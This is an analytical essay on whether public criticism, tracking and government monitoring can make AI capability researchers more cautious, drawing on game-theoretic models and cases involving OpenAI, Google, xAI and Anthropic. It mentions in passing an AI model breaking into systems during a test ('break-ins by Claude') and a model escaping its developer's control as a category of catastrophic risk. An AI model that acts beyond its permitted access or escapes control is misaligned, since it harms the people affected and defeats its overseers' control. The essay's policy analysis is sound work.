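# Whether social pressure and monitoring can make AI capability researchers more cautious

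## Capability research, caution, and three ways to press for it

Capability research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Examples include a training method that lets a model stay on a task for a day instead of an hour, and a technique that halves computing costs. Safety research aims to keep AI systems under control and prevent harm from them. Some work overlaps, since a tool that shows engineers why a model fails may help them both control and improve it, but most projects clearly belong to one category. Some people fear that capability research is becoming dangerous, and they have tried to make the researchers more careful by criticising them publicly, tracking what each group does and asking governments to monitor them. Whether this works depends a good deal on who the researchers are and what they stand to lose.

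Companies do most of the work on the most capable AI systems, known as the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts industry's share of notable models at over 90% and finds the frontier increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. Most of these are American or Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the survey, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The news site Quartz gave 50 and 30, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the United States leads in both counts.

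*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes by Aaron Scher and colleagues, estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the frontier. Looser definitions include many more people. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter. The low figures are encouraging for anyone who hopes to use social pressure, because a few hundred specialists can know one another's reputations. But this advantage may not last, because Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research, and they have no professional reputation to protect.

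These groups compete for money, staff and standing, and the three are hard to separate. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Quartz, although Chinese government funds add a great deal to the Chinese figure. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology columnist M.G. Siegler describes a race for talent, for the best models, or simply for the models with the best test scores. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor, and the lead had changed hands repeatedly over the previous year. A company that stops for three months therefore risks losing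 its rank, and with it the researchers who want to work on the best models and the investors who follow the rankings.

Employees describe their own situation similarly. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 staff of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They are well placed to know, but they also have a motive to believe it, since it moves the blame from their employer to the race. Outsiders without that motive have reached a similar view. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, points to competing incentives that could make a slowdown unlikely.

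### What counts as caution

Caution, in the sense that matters for this question, consists of observable acts that trade speed for safety. A group is cautious when it does things like these:

- it tests a system for dangerous abilities before it trains the system further or releases it;
- it delays a training run or a release until safeguards are ready;
- it withholds a model or a result because of the harm that might follow;
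- it admits outside auditors and gives them real access;
- it drops a line of work.

The group gives up time, or something else it could have had, and an outsider can check, at least in principle, whether it did. The definition leaves out motives, which is mostly an advantage, but it does require that the act improve safety. Stanford HAI reports that the leading companies increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model). Purely commercial secrecy of this kind doesn't meet the definition, because a company that hides its model's size from competitors hasn't slowed down to protect anyone.

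Statements of concern also fail. At the end of November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for rules or limits on their own industry. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after an earlier round of calls in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. A company can also make such a call without giving anything up. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. Sacks may well be wrong about Amodei, but anyone who hears a large company ask for regulation can suspect the same motive. That suspicion is much harder to apply to a company that delays training its next model, as Anthropic did that autumn.

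### What pressure has to achieve

Pressure on researchers makes the world safer only if four things happen in turn:

1. Someone learns what a group is doing.
2. The group pays a cost for doing it, or someone persuades the group that it should stop.
3. The group changes its research.
4. Total risk falls, instead of moving elsewhere.

The whole chain is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chain would succeed about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

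It has always been hard to learn what a group is doing when its experiments are small. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. Developers had worked out around half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to see, and a group must eventually run them because many ideas that do well in small trials do badly in big ones. So outsiders have a poor chance of noticing capability research early on, but a fair chance in its late stages.

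The choice between imposing a cost and persuading comes from older work on how to influence engineers. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished extrinsic measures, which impose constraints or incentives on AI developers from outside, from intrinsic ones, which make the developers themselves want to build safer systems. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper gives social norms, respected messengers, careful framing and stigma as examples of the intrinsic kind. Extrinsic measures need machinery to check compliance and punish breaches, since they start from the premise that developers would otherwise choose differently. Baum's more useful observation is that the two interact. A rule provokes a reaction among the people under it, and the reaction can decide whether the rule works: some rules succeed with very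 little enforcement because people come to agree with them. Presumably the opposite also happens, and a stigma that researchers find unfair hardens them. (Stigma sits a little awkwardly in Baum's scheme anyway. It can change what a researcher wants, but it can also work as a plain penalty on one who has not changed his mind at all.)

Even a group that feels the pressure may satisfy its critics by rewriting its public description of a project or hiding the project, without becoming more cautious.

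Displacement occurs when one group holds back and another does the same work instead, so that total risk hardly falls. Suppose two rival companies, Alder and Birch, are developing the same training method. Alder will finish in March, spend two months on outside tests and release its model in May. Birch will finish in June and release its model at once, without outside tests. If critics persuade Alder to drop the project, they delay the first release by a month, but the model released is untested. If Alder's idle engineers then take jobs at Birch, Birch may finish in April and release an untested model a month before Alder would have released a tested one.

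If Alder's project would have added risk R, and other groups put back a share d of that risk once Alder stops, then stopping lowers total risk by R(1 − d). When d is near 1, stopping achieves almost nothing, and when d is above 1, as in the version with the departing engineers, it does harm. But d need not be high. Birch may have been hurrying only because Alder was ahead, or it may have been relying on Alder's published results, in which case Alder's withdrawal slows both companies and d is negative. People who dismiss all unilateral restraint because "someone else will do it" are implicitly assuming, usually without explaining why, that d equals 1.

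Nobody can simply measure whether pressure has lowered total risk or only moved it, so claims either way rest on inference from what rivals did next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists even basic indicators as work still to do, including whether automated safety progress is keeping pace with automated capability progress.

### Criticism, tracking and monitoring

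Public criticism means naming a company, project or person and saying that the work is too dangerous. It may shame or convince the target, and the critic often does not know which to expect. Tracking is quieter. Outsiders record what each group builds, tests and promises so that customers, recruits and officials can compare the groups.

Government monitoring adds legal powers and, sometimes, secrecy. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without such monitoring, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends that governments follow progress both at home and abroad. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes much further and lists tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers as an option.

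All of these methods depend on information that is itself dangerous. To explain why a line of research is alarming, a critic has to say what it makes possible and roughly how. This creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The hazard is worse because so many ideas fail at scale. A rival may already have a dozen promising small results and not know which justifies a large experiment. An indignant article reporting that one company's new design has produced a startling jump in ability would help the rival choose. Officials can reduce the hazard by keeping their findings confidential, but only as far as they can prevent leaks, and they then can't use public shame to press for caution.

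### Early statements of the question

The wish to stop such work is older than the computer. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" upon machines. The computer scientist Bill Joy later suggested that people might have to give up at least some research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) contains the fullest early collection of proposals. The journal *Physica Scripta* published it online in December 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, had issued an earlier version under the same title as a technical report in 2013.

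They gathered several proposals for regulation. One, partly Yampolskiy's own, was modelled on the boards that review medical and social research at universities. A board would examine AGI-related projects and could impose anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban, while encouraging work on safety. Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern", and he included oversight of scientific publications. McGinnis argued instead that governments should leave AGI research alone and fund the safe kind.

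Review boards and research funding could both promote what the survey calls differential intellectual progress, in which work that reduces risk outpaces work that increases it. But Sotala and Yampolskiy note that people do not reliably know which work does which. For example, better communication networks might give a dangerous system more machines to reach, or might make those machines harder to attack.

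Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted mass surveillance, which they thought ethically troubling and politically unlikely for the sake of AGI alone. Shulman had suggested automated inspectors that would monitor everything but report only treaty violations, so states would not have to expose their secrets. How much surveillance is needed depends on how easily a group can build AGI in secret. Several writers had argued that AGI would be far easier to hide than a nuclear weapon. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Twelve years later, their reply seems right about the final, expensive stages but not about the small experiments that Scher describes.

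They rejected giving up the research altogether. Hughes had argued that a ban would only push the technology into other countries. McKibben's historical examples of restraint did not persuade them, since Japan relinquished firearms in the 1600s but went on to fight in the Second World War. They found no case in which people had successfully relinquished a general, multi-use technology "for good". But someone who wants only enough time to make AI safe could regard a pause far shorter than Japan's as a complete success, so this last objection is much weaker against delay than against permanent abandonment.

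They supported regulation in general, chiefly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, and treated funding for research into safe AGI as the primary remedy. But they warned that regulation may prove ineffective if developers privately think the fears are overblown and obey only the letter of the law. Convincing governments might therefore not be enough, and the much larger group of people working in the field may need convincing as well. At the time, mainstream academic opinion did not regard AGI as a serious threat. By July 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI research but does not commit any of its signatories to slowing their own.

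## When the threat of lost reputation makes safety pay

A developer that considers the fears about AI overblown may still act carefully if it would lose customers by being careless. This requires someone to find out which developers are careless, and enough users to act on that information. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can be used to calculate how many users are enough. The model is a game between developers and users, with no government. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members copy whichever strategies are earning more, so the players don't need to plan ahead or have a conscience.

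### The game and its break-even point

In each round, one user meets one developer. The developer has made either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the safe one costs c more to make. If the user adopts the product, the developer earns B whether or not it is safe. The user gains g from a safe product and loses h from an unsafe one, where h is larger than g.

Users can't tell the two kinds apart by themselves. Some adopt everything and some adopt nothing. Others follow free media, which do not investigate and are right half the time, by luck. The rest pay a price m for good media, which investigate and are right with probability q. Averaged over many meetings, the payoffs are these:

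| What the user does | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns | User gets from a safe developer | User gets from an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | −c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopts | B − c | B | g | −h |
| Follows free media | B/2 − c | B/2 | g/2 | −h/2 |
| Pays for good media | qB − c | (1 − q)B | qg − m | −(1 − q)h − m |

In the first three rows a safe developer sells exactly as often as an unsafe one and is worse off by c. Only users who pay for good media treat the two differently. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so against these users safety brings in an extra (2q − 1)B. If s is the share of users who follow good media, safety pays a developer only if

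(2q − 1) × s × B > c.

Suppose adoption is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 1, and good media are right nine times in ten. Then 0.8 × 4 × s must exceed 1, so about 31% of users must follow good media. The other 69% also get safer products, even if they buy blindly, because the minority's purchases are enough to change what developers do. If good media are right only six times in ten, the left side falls short of 1, reaching only 0.8 even when every user follows them. For this developer, good media must be right more than 62.5% of the time to make safety worthwhile at any share of followers.

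The factor 2q − 1 is the chance that the media clear a careful developer minus the chance that they clear a careless one. The model uses a single q for both kinds of error, but the same difference matters if the error rates differ. A critic who condemns every developer clears nobody, so the difference is zero and no developer gains anything by being careful. This holds even if nine in ten developers are careless and the critic is therefore right 90% of the time.

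### Why scrutiny fades as it succeeds

Users have their own calculation to make. A user who switches from adopting everything to paying for good media avoids a share q of the unsafe products. In return the user misses a share 1 − q of the safe ones, because of false alarms, and pays m every time. If u is the share of developers who are unsafe, good media are the better choice only if

q × h × u > (1 − q) × g × (1 − u) + m.

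As u approaches zero, the left side also approaches zero but the right side does not, so users stop scrutinising developers once nearly all of them are safe.

Suppose the user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 8 from an unsafe one, and a good report costs 1. The user then does better to adopt every product than to rely on reports when fewer than about 18% of developers are unsafe. Free reports would lower that threshold to about 5%, but not to zero, because false alarms would still lead the user to reject some safe products.

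Users then cancel their subscriptions, and once fewer than 31% follow good media, developers do better by being unsafe. Unsafe developers become more common until users lose enough that reports are worth buying again, and the cycle repeats. Neither side gains by changing when 31% of users follow good media and 18% of developers are unsafe, but the two shares keep circling these values without settling on them.

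The 18% depends only on the accuracy and price of reports and on what users gain and lose by adopting. If a government pays half the cost of safety, the share of users who need to watch falls to 16% and users watch less, but 18% of developers are still unsafe at the balance point. If the government instead pays half the price of the reports, the unsafe share falls to about 12%. In this model, money spent on reporting does more for safety than money spent on making safety cheaper, at least once a culture of scrutiny exists.

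Safe development is harder to establish when few developers are already safe. When fewer than about 41% are, a user does best to adopt nothing, because even with good reports they would adopt too many unsafe products to justify the reports' price. A developer that becomes careful in such a market pays for safety but finds few customers.

### What the simulations found

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues followed these populations in two ways. They solved equations for infinitely large populations in which better-paid strategies spread, and they simulated 100 users and 50 developers who copied better-paid peers and occasionally tried something at random. The standard settings have the same proportions as the example above, at a tenth of the size. (The amounts below are multiplied by ten to match it.)

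Both methods produced safe products and willing users over a wide range of settings, with the cycles just described. Safe development broke down when safety cost more than about 2.5, or when good reports cost more than about 3.5. The first limit fits the break-even condition, which puts a ceiling of 3.2 on the cost of safety. The second looks too high, because under the model's payoffs a report that costs more than about 2.1 is never a user's best choice, whatever the share of safe developers. Cooperation above that cost may therefore only reflect a slow decline from the starting mix.

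The outcome depends a good deal on the starting mix. Of nearly 1.2 million starting points, 38.6% ended in complete collapse, with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In one pair of runs, populations that began with 50% safe developers cycled indefinitely, while those that began with 45% collapsed. The smaller simulated populations regularly recovered from collapse because a few players kept experimenting.

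The average cooperation score over all starting points was 0.54. The score averages the share of developers who make safe products and the share of users who adopt, so it rises even when users blindly adopt unsafe products. If the collapsed cases count as zero, the rest average about 0.88, close to the 0.87 that the balance point would give. Even in this model's good outcome, therefore, nearly one in five developers still makes unsafe products.

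*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, models users who each deal with the same developer over ten rounds and can check the product themselves. It defines trust as checking less often. One kind of user checks every time until the developer has been safe for three rounds running, then checks a quarter of the time. An unsafe developer who meets a vigilant user sells once instead of ten times. In the simulated populations, developers quickly became safe when checks were cheap. At a middling cost, they swung between almost all safe and almost all unsafe. When checks were expensive, users adopted the product without checking, developers exploited them, and users then left altogether.

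But the lasting result depends on a penalty rather than on reputation. A world of safe developers and fully trusting users is stable only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues built this penalty into the model's payoffs, so it applies even when users have stopped looking. That seems to solve the problem of fading scrutiny, but outside the model somebody still has to find the offenders, and the people paid to find them may also become less vigilant.

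### Regulators with interests of their own

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) had already included regulators and media commentators as players. A regulator chooses whether to pay for effective checking. It benefits whenever users adopt AI, for instance through taxes. It also receives a reward for catching an unsafe developer, who pays a fine. Commentators choose whether to investigate a product before recommending it, and they gain reputation when they are right and lose some when they are wrong.

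Commentators have a break-even condition much like the developers'. Investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than the product of three quantities: the share of users who listen, the chance that an uninvestigated verdict is wrong, and the total reputation at stake (what a right verdict earns plus what a wrong one loses). If everyone listens and guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation that costs 5 is worthwhile only when more than 10 is at stake. In the simulations, honest reporting collapsed when the stakes were low, and unsafe development rose. Commentators therefore need reputations they can lose, which is a problem where anonymous accounts do much of the commenting.

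In one version of the game, where commentators investigate developers, good reporting kept developers acting safely without help from the state, and regulators stopped checking properly. A regulator gains from checking only when it catches an unsafe developer whose product people are using. Good reporting steers users away from unsafe products, so the regulator would spend money on checks and catch nobody.

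This finding is plausible but less informative than it sounds, because the simulation gave regulators no reason to be diligent even under bad media. Checking reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.5, and catching an unsafe product added 1. Even with no honest reporting and every developer unsafe, only half of the unsafe products would reach users, so the regulator would just break even by checking. The direction of the effect does hold generally in this version, since a regulator gains less by checking when there is more good reporting.

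In the other version, commentators investigate the regulators, and users adopt AI only when they hear that the regulator is doing its job, so a lax regulator loses the benefits of adoption. Balabanova and colleagues show that a world in which all four groups behave well is stable under three conditions: the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on checks, the fine exceeds the extra cost of safety, and commentators have enough reputation at stake to investigate. It is never stable when commentators watch only developers, because a regulator can then always gain by stopping its checks. This suggests that journalists who want safety rules to last should spend some of their time investigating the officials who enforce them.

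Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The models playing regulators mostly declined to check in both versions, contrary to the theory's more hopeful prediction for the second. This is weak evidence about real officials, because each game lasted a single round and the payoffs were written into the prompt, but it was the only test of that prediction.

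### From unsafe products to dangerous research

All of this concerns products that harm their users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they left out harm to society at large. That omission is serious for capability research, because the people who fear such research mostly fear that it will harm everyone.

Suppose that a careless company's model is worth 4 to its user, the same as a careful company's, and that the danger falls on strangers. A report can then only hurt the user, who pays for it and may avoid useful products because of it. No self-interested user would buy one, however accurate, so s is zero and caution is never profitable. The required 31% would have to be people who care about the strangers. Such people exist, and they have less reason than ordinary customers to stop watching when their own losses fall, since those losses never motivated them. But we can't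 estimate their number from a theory of self-interested users. The claim that media alone could regulate developers therefore doesn't carry over from products to research.

Secrecy weakens the pressure further. Google adjusted its AI search answers after one that recommended glue on pizza spread online, but anyone could see that fault on a screen. Outsiders see much less of a research project, particularly of the small early experiments that Scher describes. If reporters can learn about only a fraction k of projects, the condition becomes

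k × (2q − 1) × s × B > c.

With the earlier numbers, the share of the audience that must act on good reports doubles to about 63% when only half of all projects are visible. If fewer than 31% are visible, caution isn't worthwhile for a company even if the whole audience acts on good reports. Both figures assume that the company cannot predict which projects outsiders will notice. A company that can predict this will be careful on those projects and carry on as before on the rest.

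Caution is also likely to cost more in research. A firm that makes a safer product mostly pays for extra work, but a laboratory that delays a training run may also fall behind its rivals. If this raises the cost, c, from 1 to 3, the required share rises from 31% to 94%, even when every project is visible.

However, customers are only one of the audiences that can punish a laboratory, and perhaps the least suitable one. The condition applies to any audience whose members can each withhold something, where B is what the company would lose if they all did. Suppose a company depends on 300 researchers, and losing them all would cost it 20, five times what its customers are worth. If the loss is proportional to the number who leave, caution that costs 1 pays for itself once about 19 researchers, or 6%, would leave over an accurate report of carelessness. Staff can also see much of the work for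 themselves, so both k and q are higher for them than for the public. But leaving is harder for researchers than for customers, because they give up a salary and perhaps valuable shares.

Investors are a less promising audience because they may profit from a company's haste unless customers, staff or courts punish it. They can amplify pressure from others but have little reason to start it. The formula does not fit legislators, because they need a majority to impose any fine, whereas customers can withhold revenue in proportion to their number. A company therefore has to estimate the chance that a majority will form, and it can reasonably ignore a good deal of criticism from legislators while that chance stays small.

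For all these audiences, criticism rewards caution only if it distinguishes careful groups from careless ones. Scrutiny also fades wherever the watchers' reward depends on finding offenders, and this is more dangerous in research than in the market for products. When scrutiny of products fades, unsafe developers return, users get hurt, and reports become worth buying again. That correction is tolerable when each failure harms one user, but the first serious failure in research might be irreversible, and scrutiny would return only after it. Watchers of capability research would need an income that continues through long periods in which they find nothing wrong.

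## What public criticism of AI companies has changed

Companies change course for many reasons and seldom credit their critics, so it is hard to show that they respond to criticism as the theory predicts. Judging each case fairly requires knowing what the company did before the criticism, what its critics said, what it did afterwards and how soon, what reason it offered, and what it gave up by changing.

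When a company reverses a decision within days of public criticism, other causes have had little time to act, whereas over two months an election or a new law may intervene. The company's stated reason is weaker evidence than the timing, since it may thank its critics out of politeness or ignore them out of pride. A concession that requires the company to give up nothing isn't caution, though it may make caution more likely later.

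### Contracts: OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published company documents, some bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was removing the clause from its standard paperwork and releasing them from the promise, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

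The reversal took six days, and OpenAI withdrew the same provisions that Piper had exposed, so it is hard to think of a cause other than her reporting. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. By its own account, it had never carried out the threat, and former employees with something serious to report might have reported it anyway. But former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders what a company is doing.

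The effect also spread to Anthropic. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and wrote that Anthropic was removing them.

### Disclosure: the late reports of Google and xAI

Google had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 that it would publish safety information about its important new models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Journalists and policy researchers complained. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics said had too little detail to assess the model. Google published fuller documents later that spring. In August, 60 British parliamentarians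 signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November and published both a model card and a report under its safety framework that month.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety policy. On 9 July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible and reckless. Six weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published a model card and a risk management framework.

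Both companies had already promised these documents, so critics may only have sped up their publication. The documents also took little work, perhaps a few weeks for a small team. A report that appears after a release can't change the decision to release, so neither company clearly became more cautious in its research. The complaints did help show that voluntary promises to disclose were unreliable. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on new frontier models when they release them. Critics there can now watch for violations of the law instead of having to shame companies into publishing.

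### Lobbying: Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws like California's only in return for a very strong federal standard. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and many people who work on AI safety thought the bill broke that principle.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it had to persuade a federal court. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast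 of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a stop order would expire after 45 days and that the government would then have to prove its case again. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which one Republican and one Democratic representative had introduced in July. According to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting models. Hashim's main charge in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) is that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation,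 warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding checks.

Bullock also called the bill "pretty reasonable" and noted that no other frontier company had offered one, in remarks reprinted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the bill was weakest where a president with a grudge against a company could most easily abuse the government's powers. Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration that year, so it had reason to fear such abuse. Wiblin accepts this but thinks it is a reason to leave the power to halt a model with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general petition the same court.

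Anthropic answered within two days. On 18 October its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company would revise the wording on state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and consider how to stop companies shopping for lenient evaluators. In his full statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he described the draft as an attempt to put existing ideas into legal language for congressional offices that wanted to see it. He kept the central design, in which a court decides. Mowshowitz objected that courts can handle ordinary workplace dangers that way, but that the government must be able to halt a frontier AI model first and argue later.

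Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that was much closer to what the critics wanted:

| Point of dispute | Draft leaked on 16 October | Outline of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm, proved in court | Abilities above set limits without matching safeguards |
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, without licensing | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
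| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States free to go further in most areas |

The criticism clearly prompted the quick promise to revise the draft, since Cimino answered the complaints one by one. The larger change may instead be explained by the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. A bill that overrode state laws was less likely to pass in the new Congress, so Anthropic would have had reason to drop the idea even if nobody had complained. Cimino had also said in October that Anthropic was already working on policies for controlling the pace of development. Criticism therefore probably sped up a move that the election made prudent, but nobody can say by how much.

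The concession has cost Anthropic little so far. Under the outline, an agency could stop one of the company's training runs, which could be very expensive. But that would require a law, and a federal law would need the signature of a president who has warned against strict regulation. If a rule has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the expected cost to a company of proposing it is at most a tenth of what the company would lose if it passed.

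### The research itself: Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment. People who had praised the commitment objected, but Anthropic did not restore it, and that autumn Amodei was still defending the change as necessary for flexibility.

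He did so in reply to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct over the previous year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints the exchange, and it allows a comparison within a single company. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters better:

- a letter to Congress, later partly retracted, that blamed break-ins by Claude on a misconfigured test;
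- a remark that a company can't do safety from second place;
- the draft bill.

All three concerned what Anthropic had said or proposed. He conceded nothing on the other six. Four of those were about building chips, buying computing power and using AI to speed up AI research, which he regarded as ordinary business. The other two were the weakened pledge and a separate, looser safety framework that Anthropic had written to comply with the law. Calvin chose the nine items, so the count proves little by itself, but the split is what one would expect if criticism often changed what companies say and rarely changed their research.

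Amodei replied with a list of his own. He wrote that Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. It also filters questions about biology so strictly that competitors use this against it when selling to scientists. These choices hurt Anthropic commercially, though Mowshowitz suspects that circumstances forced some of them. But if Amodei is right, Anthropic made them because of its own strategy, and outside critics deserve little credit.

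Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and improve its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause and did not mention critics. The delay changed research and may partly result from years of argument about pauses, but nothing links it to a particular complaint. Without a pledge, critics also have no promise to cite if Anthropic does not delay again.

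### Why companies give way

Wiblin argued in late 2026 that holding AI companies to account has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put into it. He thinks it works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that they will struggle to keep and hire talented people if staff decide they are working for "the bad guys". He expects public pressure to become more important because AI is moving faster than legislatures can. He therefore wants more staff who object, more investigative reporting and more experts who explain precisely what a company has done wrong.

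Amodei's account of recruitment supports the second reason, and he knows the market firsthand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. A rival then learns that its carelessness is losing it recruits, which a newspaper article can't show it. But Amodei is a chief executive who believes that his company improves the industry by example, so he has an obvious interest in this story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise Anthropic's safety practices to show that they would fit in, so rivals may hear more enthusiasm for safety than recruits feel.

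The fear of losing staff explains the OpenAI case well, because the clauses threatened employees' own money and so gave every one of them a personal reason to be angry. That fear explains the failure over the pause pledge less well, because Anthropic probably has more employees who care about pausing than any of its rivals. Perhaps they agreed with the change, or disliked it but not enough to leave. The theory predicts concessions only where staff are unhappy enough to threaten their employer with a real loss, and Wiblin does not say how to predict when that will happen.

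His claim about the return on effort also leaves out the campaigns that failed, which people are less likely to remember. If companies met only one in ten serious demands, the effort behind the other nine should count too. Still, one reporter with good sources did most of the work in the OpenAI case, and so small an effort might be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that he thought it unrealistic to stop AI development unconditionally. He preferred standards that would let companies proceed only if they showed that their systems were safe, with outsiders checking. He thought outside pressure would help mainly by making people take the risks seriously, which would create the political will for such standards. He accepted that an adversarial movement might also do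 good by gaining time.

One critic told Karnofsky that a careful company will resist any rule that slows it substantially, because it needs investors and talented staff, and that campaigners should concentrate on slowing the companies down. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since large firms in other industries have often supported rules that slowed everyone. The draft bill is weak evidence for both views. Anthropic did ask for regulation, but its first proposal would have been very hard to use against the company.

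The two views imply different measures of success. A campaign that does not change the company fails by Wiblin's standard, but it can still succeed by Karnofsky's if legislators were listening.

### What shaming has done in workplace safety

A good study from outside AI suggests that concessions by the criticised company are too narrow a measure for another reason. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces that received large fines for safety violations, usually above about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cut-off with the neighbours of those fined just below it. Workplaces fined $41,000 and $39,000 otherwise differ little, so the comparison is close to an experiment that assigns bad publicity at random.

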